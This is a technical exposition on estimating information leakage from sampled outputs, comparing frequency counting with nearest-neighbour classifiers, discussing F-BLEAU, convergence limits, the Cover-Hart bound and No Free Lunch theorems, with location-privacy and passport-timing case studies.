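The number of samples needed depends on θ, a known lower limit on the probability of the rarest secret that can occur. For a fixed accuracy, an evaluator needs at least on the order of k/(θ log k) samples, and on the order of k log|S|/θ are enough, where |S| is the number of secrets. Without a known θ, no finite number is enough. This is because a very rare secret counts as much as a common one in this measure, but as few as a fraction θ of the samples may carry information about it. An evaluator who picks the secrets can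 limit this problem by making them equally likely, so that 100 secrets give θ = 1/100.

Only avoiding an underestimate takes far fewer samples, and the number does not depend on k. For 100 equally likely secrets, the formula in Issa and colleagues gives about 68,000 samples for 95% confidence that the estimate is no more than 1 bit too low. But their estimator is a version of the plug-in estimate, so if no output repeats, the estimate is close to the maximum of 6.6 bits whether or not the system leaks.

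### Possible outputs and outputs that occur

All these results use the number of possible outputs, which can be far larger than the number that ever occur. The Blahut-Arimoto location mechanism could have reported any of 115,600 locations, but at its noisiest setting it produced only 19 different ones in 100,000 samples. Here, the lookup classifier came within 10% of the true Bayes risk after 37 samples and within 1% after 1,671. With the planar geometric mechanism, which spreads its reports over the same locations, the classifier had not come within 10% after 75,000 samples.

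Coverage depends heavily on the choice of k. After 37 samples, the formula gives 86% coverage for 19 equally likely outputs and 0.03% for 115,600. Other locations may be possible, but outputs still unseen after 100,000 samples almost certainly have very little total probability, and they cannot change the vulnerability by more than that total.

Confusing the declared number of outputs with the number in the data can spoil an evaluation. Cherubin and colleagues think leakiEst rejected the Blahut-Arimoto samples as too few because it used the declared number, which would be easy to fix.

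Wider noise also increases the number of samples needed. Cherubin and colleagues simulated systems with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, in which random noise moves the output away from a central value for each secret. The lookup classifier needed 1,994 samples to meet their loosest test of convergence when the noise was narrow, and 18,110 when it was ten times wider.

An evaluator can measure coverage without knowing k by checking what share of held-out outputs also appear in the training samples. If none of 300 held-out outputs appears there, coverage is below 1% with 95% confidence, and a lookup classifier will do little better than blind guessing.

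### When counting could work for a language model

A language model's replies can also take only a few forms. If a prompt restricts the model to "yes", "no" or "unsure", each row of the channel has three entries, and a few thousand samples per secret are enough to estimate them well.

The number of possible outputs grows quickly if the observer sees several replies under the same secret. Twenty replies, each with three possible answers, can form 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. But if the replies are independent answers to the same prompt, their order carries no information about the secret. The evaluator then needs to record only how many times each answer occurred, which leaves 231 possible tallies.

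Another option is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so in principle one run per secret reveals the whole channel, which means 100 runs for a two-digit secret. However, commercial services do not always return the same text twice, even at this setting.

This channel applies only to one fixed context. If the 100 runs produce 100 different texts, the Bayes risk is 0 for an observer who knows every other word in the context. A real observer usually does not know the user's other appointments or messages, so the evaluator has to vary the rest of the context to represent that uncertainty, and this increases the number of different replies again.

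The evaluator can also count a coarse summary of each reply, such as its length in ten bands, but this measures only the leakage that the summary preserves. The number of samples needed still depends on the number of secrets. With 100 equally likely secrets, ten equally common bands, no leak and 100,000 samples, each combination of secret and band occurs about 100 times, but the most frequent secret in each band occurs about 125 times by chance. The plug-in vulnerability is then 0.0125 instead of 0.01, a false leak of about 0.3 bits.

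Free text defeats counting even if the model uses only a minute fraction of the 10^470 possible replies. Suppose that a reply contains a certain number of points where the model chooses between two equally likely words, that everything else is fixed, and that every combination of choices gives a different text:

| Two-way choices in the reply | Different replies | Samples for 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
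| 10 | 1,024 | 4,700 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 4.8 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 4.9 billion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 5.8 × 10^30 |

Each additional binary choice in a reply doubles the number of samples that counting needs. Counting is practical for ten such choices but requires a great many samples for twenty, and a reply of a few paragraphs may well contain a hundred.

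## Using a classifier's error as an estimate of the Bayes risk

A lookup classifier can only guess when an output was not in its training samples. Other classifiers can compare the new output with similar ones in the samples, so they can work even if no output ever repeats. Their error can also estimate the Bayes risk, R*, but only under certain conditions.

### The argument in three steps

1. The Bayes risk is the error of the ideal classifier, because naming a secret after seeing an output is an ordinary classification problem.
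2. Some learning methods approach that error. Let R_n be the true error of the classifier that a method produces from n training samples. The method is *consistent* for a system if the average of R_n over all possible training sets approaches R* as n grows. It is *universally consistent* if this happens for every joint distribution of secrets and outputs.
3. A classifier's error on held-out samples equals its true error on average.

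With enough samples, the held-out error of a universally consistent method is close to the Bayes risk R*. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that any such method can be used to estimate leakage. Counting is a special case, because the lookup classifier is universally consistent when the number of possible outputs is finite.

Many common methods are not universally consistent. For example, a method that can only learn a threshold predicts one secret for outputs below some number and the other secret for outputs above it. In system B, the secret determines whether the output is even or odd, so this method's error stays close to 0.5 however many samples it has, even though R* is 0.

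The weak point of the argument is the second step, because consistency only describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit. It does not bound the gap between R_n and R* after 1,000 or a million samples.

### Nearest neighbours

The *nearest-neighbour classifier* stores the training samples and, given a new output, guesses the secret paired with the closest stored output. The evaluator must choose a measure of distance, such as the difference between two response times. If several stored outputs are equally close, Cherubin and colleagues choose the most common secret among them.

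If an output has appeared in training, its copies are at distance zero, and with this rule for ties the nearest-neighbour classifier names the secret seen most often with it, as the lookup classifier does. The two classifiers can therefore differ only on outputs that have not appeared in training. When the number of possible outputs is finite, the training samples eventually include all of them, and the two classifiers become identical. That makes the nearest-neighbour classifier universally consistent for finite outputs.

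This proof relies on every output having appeared in the samples, so it gives no reason to expect nearest neighbours to need fewer samples than counting. Any advantage comes before that point and depends on whether similar outputs tend to come from the same secret.

The rule for ties also matters. The usual nearest-neighbor classifier, which Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi describe in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), uses a single closest sample even if several samples are tied. For an output that comes from secret a 60% of the time and from secret b 40% of the time, its error stays at 0.48 however many samples it has, while the ideal classifier's error is 0.40. Continuous outputs cause the same problem under any rule for ties, because they practically never repeat.

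The remedy is to consult more neighbours. The *k-nearest-neighbour classifier* names the most common secret among the k closest training samples. For outputs with the same 60–40 split, its error approaches these values as n grows and k stays fixed:

| Neighbours (k) | Error in the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.470 |
| 11 | 0.449 |
| 101 | 0.404 |
| Ideal classifier | 0.400 |

For the classifier's error to reach R* in every case, k has to grow without limit as n grows, and k/n has to shrink to zero so that the neighbours get ever closer to the new output. If k equalled n, every training sample would count equally and the classifier would predict the same secret for every output.

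In 1977 Charles Stone proved that these two conditions are sufficient when each output is a fixed-length list of numbers and distance is Euclidean. According to Devroye and colleagues, this was the first proof of universal consistency for any method.

The theorem does not require the secret's probabilities to vary smoothly from one output to the next. Devroye and colleagues give an example in which one secret produces a random real number between 0 and 1 and the other produces a random fraction. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every real number, so every interval contains possible outputs of both secrets. With enough training samples, a classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour still tells the secrets apart almost without error. Nearly all the second secret's outputs come from a finite list of fractions. Once all of these have appeared in training, the classifier labels them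 correctly, and samples from the first secret fill the gaps between them.

Cherubin and colleagues state Stone's theorem too broadly, for any distance that makes the output space separable (meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space). *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) explains that consistency in general metric spaces depends on a further condition, named after Abram Besicovitch. Roughly, the average probability of a secret over a small ball around an output must approach its probability at the output itself. Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020) directly prove consistency for a large class of metric spaces, which are "sigma-finite dimensional" in a sense due to Nagata. An evaluator can rely on Stone's original result when outputs are represented as fixed-length lists of numbers and compared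 by Euclidean distance, but has to check that the theorem applies when inventing a distance for another kind of infinite output space.

Meeting the two conditions on k does not make the limit reachable in practice either. F-BLEAU, the tool by Cherubin and colleagues, sets k to the natural or base-10 logarithm of n. The natural logarithm gives k = 11 at about 60,000 samples, but k would reach 101 only at about 7 × 10^43 samples. With continuous outputs and a 60–40 split, an evaluator using this setting would therefore get an error of about 0.45 from any feasible number of samples, even if every neighbour were arbitrarily close.

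### The procedure

An evaluation with a classifier has six steps:

1. Choose a prior and draw a secret from it at random for each sample.
2. Run the system with that secret and record the secret together with the output.
3. Shuffle the pairs and set some of them aside as held-out data. Cherubin and colleagues held out a quarter of their 100,000 location samples.
4. Train the classifier on the first n training samples, for larger and larger n, and measure each version's error on the same held-out data.
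5. Plot the error against n and see whether it is still falling.
6. Compare the error with R₀, the error of blind guessing under the same prior. The estimated multiplicative leakage is (1 − error)/(1 − R₀).

The documentation for F-BLEAU by Cherubin and colleagues contains a worked example with 100,000 samples, a fifth of them held out. The outputs have geometric noise, and the true Bayes risk, calculated from the system's definition, is 0.456. Blind guessing has an error of 0.913, and the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, with k = ln n, has an error of 0.473. The estimated multiplicative leakage is therefore 0.527/0.087, or about 6.06, and the min-entropy leakage is 2.60 bits. The true Bayes risk gives about 6.25 and 2.64 bits.

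If the curve is still falling at the largest n, the classifier would probably improve with more samples, and the leakage estimate is too low. A flat curve is harder to interpret. On system B, with a million possible outputs, the lookup classifier's true error falls only from 0.5 to 0.4995 over the first 1,000 samples. On a plot, the classifier would appear to have converged and the system would appear to have no leak. F-BLEAU has an optional rule that stops the run when the estimate has changed by less than a chosen amount for a chosen number of steps. On system B, this rule could easily stop the run long before the leak appeared in the estimate.

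The average error can also rise as training samples are added. Devroye and colleagues describe a system that outputs 0 under one secret and a random number between −1,000 and 1,000 under the other. If the first secret has probability 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier's average error is 0.180 after one training sample and 0.191 after two. They conjecture that every universally consistent method has an average error that rises at some point for some distribution.

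### Two sources of error and a one-sided guarantee

The difference between the measured error and the Bayes risk has two parts:

measured error − R* = (R_n − R*) + (measured error − R_n)

The term R_n − R* is the amount by which the trained classifier's risk exceeds the Bayes risk. It is never negative, and calculating it requires knowing R*. The other term is the sampling error of the test. It averages zero, and its size depends on the number of held-out samples, m.

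The sampling error is easy to bound because, for any system and any fixed classifier, the number of mistakes on m independent held-out samples follows a binomial distribution. If the classifier is right on 60% of 1,000 samples, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval is about 57% to 63%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly wider interval that does not rely on a normal approximation. The probability that the measured error differs from the classifier's true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), which gives a 95% interval of ±4.3 points for 1,000 samples.

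F-BLEAU's worked example uses 20,000 held-out samples, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.7 points. The estimate was 1.7 points above the true Bayes risk, R*, so most of the gap must have come from the classifier. A larger held-out set would have measured the classifier's error more precisely without bringing that error closer to R*.

A classifier's true success rate is a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible guesser. If a classifier has a true success rate of at least 57%, the best possible guesser also succeeds at least 57% of the time. For two equally likely secrets, the total variation distance between their output distributions is then at least 0.14, and the min-entropy leakage is at least 0.19 bits. These bounds hold even if the learning method is not consistent, because they depend only on this classifier's performance.

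The result sets no upper limit on leakage. A success rate of 60% is compatible with any Bayes risk from 0 to about 0.43, because a better classifier might find a pattern that this one missed. Likewise, a success rate of 50% shows only that this classifier could not exploit a leak with this many training samples.

Cherubin and colleagues relied on the guarantee when they tested European electronic passports. An attacker who had intercepted a passport's messages could once recognize that passport later by its response time, and researchers had proposed padding the response times to prevent this. The secret was whether the responding passport was the same one, so blind guessing had an error of 0.5. On the padded times, F-BLEAU's error was 0.490 for one passport and 0.462 for another, while leakiEst, the counting tool, found no evidence of a leak in either. Cherubin and colleagues say their results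 implicitly demonstrate attacks that succeed 51% and 54% of the time.

The 51% figure is weak evidence. The dataset had about 1,000 samples, and even a test on all of them would have a margin of error of about ±3 points. The 54% figure is only just outside that margin. Cherubin and colleagues averaged their results over 100 random splits, which removes the luck of a particular split, but all 100 splits reused the same samples.

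The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator did not use the held-out data to choose the classifier. F-BLEAU trains a classifier at every step of the curve and by default reports the lowest error. Its documentation advises users to try as many methods as possible and keep the smallest estimate. Keeping the smallest is sensible if the estimates are accurate, because every classifier's true error is at least R*. But measured errors vary by chance, and choosing the smallest favors those that happen to be too low. The reported error can therefore fall below R* and make leakage look larger than it is.

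Devroye and colleagues give a simple correction. With N classifiers, the probability that at least one measured error is off by more than ε is at most N times Hoeffding's bound. For 80,000 classifiers and 20,000 held-out samples, the 95% margin is ±1.9 points, compared with ±1.0 for a single classifier, which is tolerable. For 750 classifiers and 250 held-out samples, roughly the size of the passport experiment, it is ±14 points. These margins are pessimistic because successive classifiers on a curve make similar mistakes. A simpler solution is to choose the classifier on one held-out set and measure its error on another.

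### The Cover–Hart bound

A classifier's error is an upper limit on the Bayes risk. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed how to get a lower limit from the nearest-neighbour error, and that lower limit would cap the leakage.

Suppose there are two possible secrets, and let m be the probability of the less likely one given the output. The ideal classifier is wrong with probability m, so R* is the average of m over all outputs. With enough training samples, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the new output, so the neighbour's secret is an independent draw with the same probabilities, m and 1 − m. The nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong whenever the two outputs' secrets differ, which happens with probability 2m(1 − m).

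The function 2m(1 − m) is concave, so its average is at most its value at the average of m. If R_NN is the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour classifier, this means

R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

and solving for R* gives

R* ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − 2R_NN))

A limiting error of 0.30 therefore implies a Bayes risk between 0.18 and 0.30, so the best possible guesser succeeds between 70% and 82% of the time.

Cherubin and colleagues give the version for N secrets:

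R* ≥ (N−1)/N × (1 − √(1 − N/(N−1) × R_NN))

With 100 secrets, the same limiting error of 0.30 implies a Bayes risk of at least 0.16. Cherubin had used this bound in 2017 to evaluate defences against website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper uses encrypted traffic to work out which site someone is visiting.

The bound holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, because the proof requires the nearest neighbour's secret to have the same probabilities as the new output's. With finitely many samples, the neighbour may be far enough away that different secrets are likely there, so the nearest-neighbour error can be high even if the Bayes risk is zero.

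This estimate can be badly wrong for System B. A formula from Cherubin and colleagues for an almost identical system gives a nearest-neighbour error of about 0.474 after a million training samples. Many outputs are still missing from the samples at that point, and the closest stored number often has the opposite parity. With this error, the bound gives a Bayes risk of at least 0.39, but the true value is 0. An evaluator would conclude that no attacker could be right more than 61% of the time, although simply checking whether the output is even always gives the right answer.

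An evaluator with too few samples therefore gets a false assurance of safety, which is more dangerous than an underestimate known to be a lower limit. F-BLEAU offers the bound as an option, but the evaluator still has to judge whether the nearest-neighbour error has converged.

Cherubin and colleagues mention another way to approach R* from below, by measuring a k-nearest-neighbour classifier's error on its training data. As with the plug-in estimate, testing on the training data makes the classifier look better than it is. This error also approaches R* only as n grows, so the interval between training error and held-out error has no guaranteed width.

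### Why no number of samples is always enough

Devroye proved in 1982 that no method's error is guaranteed to be close to R* after a fixed number of samples, even 100 million. For any method, any number of samples n and any error rate below ½, there is a system with a Bayes risk of 0 on which the method's average error is above that rate.

The proof uses a system much like system B. It has K equally likely outputs, and a coin flip for each output decides which of two secrets it belongs to. Once the coins have landed, every output reveals its secret, so R* = 0. But the training samples contain no information about an output they do not include, and any method is wrong about it half the time. The probability that a new output is missing from the training samples is (1 − 1/K)^n. Averaged over all the ways the coins could land, every method therefore has an error of at least

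½(1 − 1/K)^n

and at least one way must be as bad as the average. This is exactly the lookup classifier's error on such a system, so no method can beat counting on average when outputs belong to secrets without any pattern. (The No Free Lunch theorem generalizes this point.)

With 100 million training samples, 150 million possible outputs are enough to keep the error above 0.25. A reply with only 28 two-way word choices has more possible forms than that, about 268 million.

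In this proof the bad system depends on n, and for any one system with finitely many outputs the error eventually reaches R*. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) distinguishes this kind of result from a stronger one, in which a single system is bad for all sample sizes. *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* contains a theorem of the stronger kind. It states that for any learning method and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or less and falls towards zero, however slowly, some system has a Bayes risk of 0 and an average error at least as large as the nth term of the sequence for every sample size n.

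For example, the sequence could be 1/(16 + log₁₀ n). The method's average error on the corresponding system would still be at least 4.2% after 100 million samples and at least 3.1% after 10^16. A universally consistent method's error would converge to zero, but very slowly. Such a system has infinitely many outputs, and their probabilities fall so slowly that the outputs not yet seen after n samples always have a substantial total probability.

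Estimating the Bayes risk directly, without training a good classifier, does not avoid the problem. Jiao and colleagues showed that it can take fewer samples in the worst case when the number of outputs is known. But Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that it has no guaranteed rate of convergence in general. For any estimator and any sequence of positive numbers falling to zero, there is a system with two secrets and whole-number outputs on which the estimator's average error is at least the nth number for infinitely many sample sizes n.

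Guarantees are possible if the evaluator makes assumptions about the system. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, derived finite-sample error rates that depend on the distribution of the data. The assumptions have to be strong, however. Devroye and colleagues note that their slow-rate theorems hold even if the outputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the probability of each secret is an infinitely differentiable function of the output, because such a function can still oscillate arbitrarily fast between the sampled points. They add that samples alone cannot show whether a smoothness condition holds, so an evaluator who wants an upper limit on leakage needs another reason to believe it, such as knowledge of how the system adds noise.

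## Where nearest neighbours beat counting, and where they fail

Nearest neighbours need fewer samples than counting when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. In the 2019 paper that introduced F-BLEAU, Cherubin and colleagues measured this advantage on simulated systems whose channels they knew. They could therefore compute the Bayes risk R* exactly and see how many samples the lookup classifier, the single nearest neighbour and k nearest neighbours each took to reach it.

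All the simulations had a uniform prior. The researchers trained each method on more and more samples and calculated its true error R_n from the channel, which avoids the sampling error of a held-out test. They counted a method as converged when

|R_n − R*| / R* < δ

for a chosen δ, such as 0.1 or 0.05. When R* was close to zero, they used the plain difference |R_n − R*| instead. They gave up after 500,000 samples.

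### Geometric noise

In most of the simulated systems, each of 100 secrets has its own centre, the centres are evenly spaced, and noise scatters a secret's outputs around its centre. A secret produces output o with probability proportional to e^(−ν|o − centre|), so a smaller ν means wider noise, with a typical size of 1/ν. With 10,000 possible outputs, the centres are 100 apart. The best guess is the secret with the nearest centre, and it is wrong when the noise moves the output more than 50 places, so R* is about e^(−50ν).

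| Outputs | ν | R* | δ | Counting | Nearest neighbour | k nearest, k = ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 35,016 | 333 | 768 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.364 | 0.05 | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.364 | 0.1 | 85,912 | 85,644 | 11,197 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.364 | 0.1 | over 500,000 | over 500,000 | 2,967 |

At ν = 0.1 the noise typically moves an output by 10 places, so each secret's outputs form a separate cluster. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one sample from a cluster to label all of it, and 333 samples provide about three per secret. Coverage is then only about 8%, so the lookup classifier still has to guess on the other 92% of new outputs.

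However, 333 samples were enough only by a loose standard. On average, 3.5% of the secrets have not occurred after 333 samples, and no method can identify a secret that is absent from its samples. An error within 5% of 0.007 is therefore impossible, so Cherubin and colleagues must have used the plain difference, which allows any error up to 0.057. This hardly matters for leakage, because a success rate of 94.3% instead of 99.3% lowers the estimate by 0.07 bits. The hundredfold advantage over counting is still real, because counting had to meet the same standard.

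At ν = 0.02 the typical noise is 50 places, half the distance between centres, so the clusters overlap. An output halfway between two centres could easily have come from either secret. The nearest sample's secret is then close to a random draw from the plausible ones, and copying it gives an error of about 0.52, calculated from the channel. More samples bring the nearest neighbour closer but don't make it more reliable. The error falls towards 0.364 only when outputs start to repeat and the classifier can take a majority vote among several samples at distance zero, which is the same as counting. This is why the two methods needed almost the same number of samples.

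Using k neighbours helps because the probabilities change by only about 2% from one output to the next. A sample a few places away is nearly as informative as a repeat of the output itself, so a vote among about ten neighbours is much more reliable than a single neighbour.

The system with 100,000 outputs has the same shape on a scale ten times finer. After 500,000 samples, an average of five per output, counting was still not within 10% of the Bayes risk. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier came within 10% when fewer than 3% of the outputs had appeared. But it never came within 5%, because k = ln n is only 13 at 500,000 samples, and a vote among so few neighbours leaves some error.

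Overlap between secrets does not always harm the single nearest neighbour. In another set of simulations, each secret's outputs fell around its own centre half the time and around the centre of the secret ten places higher the other half. Most outputs were then equally likely under two secrets, and R* was 0.456 at ν = 0.1. The nearest neighbour converged after 568 samples, while frequency counting needed 44,715. The overlap did no harm here because, when two secrets are equally likely, copying either one at random is as good as the best guess.

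The nearest neighbour's advantage over counting disappears when there are as many secrets as outputs. With 10,000 of each and ν = 2, the output is the secret's central value 76% of the time, so every method needs samples of nearly every secret. Counting took 95,500 samples and the nearest neighbour took 94,204. Using k = ln n neighbours took 155,403, because samples of adjacent secrets outvote the few samples of the right one.

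### A system where the nearest output is misleading

Cherubin and colleagues also built a system, called Spiky, on which nearest neighbours do worse than counting. It is system B with 10,000 equally likely outputs arranged in a circle. Even numbers belong to one secret and odd numbers to the other, so every output lies between two outputs of the opposite secret.

With q outputs and n samples, an output is missing from the training samples with probability

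a = (1 − 1/q)^n ≈ e^(−n/q)

The lookup classifier's error is half of this, a/2.

The nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong when the closest sampled output is an odd number of places away. For all the samples to be more than d places away, 2d + 1 outputs must be missing, which has a probability of about a^(2d+1). The closest sample is therefore exactly d places away with probability a^(2d−1) − a^(2d+1). Adding this up over the odd distances 1, 3, 5 and so on gives

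error = a(1 − a²)(1 + a⁴ + a⁸ + …) = a/(1 + a²)

Because a is less than 1, the denominator is less than 2, and the error is always above the lookup classifier's a/2.

| Samples | Counting | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.452 | 0.497 |
| 10,000 | 0.184 | 0.324 |
| 23,000 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| 30,000 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Once most outputs have appeared, a missing output almost certainly has a sampled output right beside it that belongs to a different secret. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore wrong about nearly every missing output, while the lookup classifier is wrong about half of them. To make up for this factor of two, the nearest-neighbour classifier needs q ln 2 extra samples, or about 6,900. In the experiment, counting reached an error of 0.05 after 22,908 samples and the nearest-neighbour classifier after 29,863, a difference of 6,955.

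The formula that Cherubin and colleagues give for the nearest neighbour's error, 2a/((1 + a²)(1 + a)), overestimates the error because it double-counts cases in which the closest samples on both sides are equally far away. It predicts that reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 36,600 samples, while the corrected formula, a/(1 + a²), predicts 29,930, very close to the measured figure. For system B with a million outputs and a million samples, the correction lowers the predicted error from 0.474 to 0.324. The Cover–Hart lower bound on the Bayes risk then falls from 0.39 to 0.20, which is still falsely reassuring because the true value is 0.

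Using more neighbours made the problem worse. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier needed 62,325 samples with k = log₁₀ n and 112,467 with k = ln n, and at some smaller sample sizes it did worse than blind guessing. With 11 votes, an output's own copies form a majority only if the samples contain at least six of them. If there are fewer, the outputs on either side outvote them.

The failure comes from the measure of distance. If the evaluator treats two numbers as close when both are even or both are odd, one sample from each secret is enough to reveal the whole leak. But an evaluator would choose that measure only after suspecting that parity mattered.

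### A random channel

To build a system with no pattern, Cherubin and colleagues filled a table of 100 secrets and 100 outputs with random numbers between 0 and 1, then scaled each row to add up to 1. The Bayes risk was 0.979, compared with an error of 0.99 for blind guessing. Counting, nearest neighbour and both versions of k nearest neighbours all converged after 10,070 samples for δ = 0.005.

The methods tie because each output has appeared about 100 times by then. All the neighbours that vote are copies of the output itself, so every method reduces to frequency counting.

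This system also shows that a relative convergence test can be uninformative when R* is high. With δ = 0.05, every method passed the test after five samples. But that tolerance allows errors up to 1.028, 5% above 0.979, so a classifier that was always wrong would also have passed. Even δ = 0.005 allows an error of 0.984, which implies a multiplicative leakage of 1.6 when the true figure is 2.1.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

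Cherubin and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall winner to the No Free Lunch theorem, from Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) gives a fully precise version for two secrets.

Take a finite or countable set of outputs with any probabilities of occurring. For each output, independently, draw the probability that it came from secret a uniformly between 0 and 1. Train any learning method on n samples from the resulting system, where n is small enough to leave some outputs unseen, and measure its error only on those unseen outputs. Then

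average error on unseen outputs = 1/2

where the average is over all systems drawn in this way and all sets of n samples. The result holds for every learning method, including blind guessing. The reason is the one behind Devroye's 1982 proof: the samples contain no information about an unseen output.

So no method can beat another on unseen outputs in every system unless we know something about the systems. If nearest neighbours do better than guessing in systems with smooth noise, they must do worse than guessing in others, such as Spiky.

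The theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good on real systems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that taking the uniform average amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, since the next new output is still a coin toss no matter how many one has seen. They see no reason to accept that assumption. Without it, they defend the weaker conclusion that every method fails on some system where another succeeds.

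In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. He adds that pointing out that the world is not uniform does not show which method suits it. An evaluator who prefers nearest neighbours therefore needs a reason to think that similar outputs come from the same secret.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets far below their original size, whereas almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are impossible to compress. They conclude in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data share a simple structure that learning methods can exploit. The systems with geometric noise are simple in the same sense, because one short formula describes all million entries of the table for 100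 secrets and 10,000 outputs, while a random table of that size needs a million separate numbers.

A simple pattern is not enough for nearest neighbours to beat counting, because the method also has to suit that pattern. Spiky has an even shorter description, yet nearest neighbours with the ordinary distance still do worse than counting on it.

The theorem covers only unseen outputs, but convergence also depends on the seen ones. It therefore doesn't support Cherubin and colleagues' inference that, for any two methods, each converges faster than the other on some system. For example, suppose a variant of the lookup classifier makes the same guesses about unseen outputs but names the less common of the two secrets for every output it has seen. On average, it is no better than the original on any system. The inference is correct for counting and nearest neighbours, however, as geometric noise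 and Spiky show.

### Real locations with added noise

Cherubin and colleagues next used real data from Gowalla, a service where people shared their locations by checking in. They divided a 3 by 3 km area of San Francisco into 400 cells, each 150 by 150 metres. The secret was the user's cell, and the prior was each cell's share of the check-ins. The largest share was about 9%.

Two of the tested privacy mechanisms add noise that makes a reported location less likely by a factor of ν for every 100 metres from the true one. The planar geometric mechanism reports one of 115,600 small cells, 15 metres wide, in a larger square around the area. The planar Laplacian mechanism can report any point in that square, so its outputs are continuous and the lookup classifier does not apply to them.

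With up to 75,000 training samples, neither counting nor the single nearest neighbour came within 10% of the Bayes risk for any level of planar geometric noise, and the single nearest neighbour also failed on Laplacian noise. The table gives the samples that k nearest neighbours needed, with k = ln n:

| ν | R* | Geometric, within 10% | Geometric, within 5% | Laplacian, within 10% | Laplacian, within 5% |
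|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.657 | 1,102 | 55,480 | 259 | not reached |
| 4 | 0.456 | 2,820 | 59,875 | 4,008 | not reached |
| 8 | 0.308 | 5,244 | 19,948 | 6,135 | 19,961 |

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier works here for the same reason as in the simulations. At ν = 2, moving 15 metres changes the probability of a report by at most 11%, so samples from surrounding cells are nearly as useful as repeated samples from the same cell.

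In the 10% figures, the noisiest mechanisms look easiest to measure partly because a 10% margin is wider when R* is higher. At ν = 2, an estimate of R* that is 10% too high puts the success rate at 0.277 instead of 0.343, which understates the leakage by 0.31 bits. With all the training data, F-BLEAU's estimates for the Laplacian mechanism were 1.802, 2.550 and 2.970 bits, against true values of 1.987, 2.631 and 3.003.

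Nearest neighbours helped little on another realistic system, a simulated circuit that raises numbers to a secret power. The output was the running time, which depends on how many 1s the secret has in binary. Even the 4,096 possible 12-bit secrets produced only 541 different running times. Counting did better for short secrets, and nearest neighbours showed no substantial advantage for longer ones.

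The outputs in all these experiments are one number or a position on a map. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested outputs made up of more numbers. They simulated two classes in several shapes, from simple clusters to nested spheres, and ran each scenario 2,500 times over a wide range of known Bayes risks. Estimates from k nearest neighbours were much more accurate overall than those from two other approaches. Keeping 95% of their errors within a range of 5 percentage points took at least 1,000 samples per class, and 2,500 when each output had four numbers. With more than four, the other approaches were more accurate than k nearest neighbours, but none of the three met that target.

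### Are the passport results better than chance?

The passport timings come from Chothia and Guha's *A Statistical Test for Information Leaks Using Continuous Mutual Information*. They recorded a message meant for one passport, then replayed it to that passport and to another from the same country. The other passport rejected the message as soon as it had checked an authentication code. The original accepted the code and decrypted the message before rejecting it, which took longer. For German, Greek and Irish passports, they replayed the message 500 times to each passport. They used 1,000 replays for the British one. To simulate a repair, they added a constant to the shorter times so that the two medians matched.

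Cherubin and colleagues averaged the errors on these padded times over 100 random splits and got 0.383, 0.490, 0.462 and 0.350 for the four passports. If nothing leaks, the standard error of a test on m samples is √(0.25/m), which is 3.2 percentage points for the 250 held-out samples of one split. Averaging uses all the samples, about 1,000, so the standard error is at best 1.6 points, the same as for a single test on 1,000 samples.

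| Estimated error | Standard errors below 0.5, m = 250 | Standard errors below 0.5, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.490 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.462 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.383 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.350 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

The errors of 0.383 and 0.350 are clearly better than chance, and leakiEst also found evidence of a leak in those two passports. The error of 0.490 is not distinguishable from chance on either calculation. It corresponds to a success rate of 51%, which would take about 9,600 independent test samples to confirm.

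The error of 0.462 differs significantly from chance only under the more generous calculation, which gives a p-value of about 0.016. Multiplying this by four to allow for the four passports gives 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If Cherubin and colleagues also kept the lowest error from each split, as F-BLEAU does by default, the evidence is even weaker.

Chothia and Guha found better evidence that at least one of these two passports leaks. They estimated the mutual information from smoothed distributions of the response times and compared it with estimates from 10,000 shuffled versions of the data. The p-value was 0 to the precision of the test for the British, Irish and German passports and 0.075 for the Greek one. Since leakiEst had found evidence of a leak in only two of the four, their test must have detected one in at least one of the other two. Four standard statistical tests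 missed the German leak, but Chothia and Guha found it again in two new sets of measurements.

Shuffling could also test a classifier's result. The evaluator would repeatedly shuffle the secrets, rerun the entire procedure, including every split and choice of method, and count how often the error was 0.462 or less.

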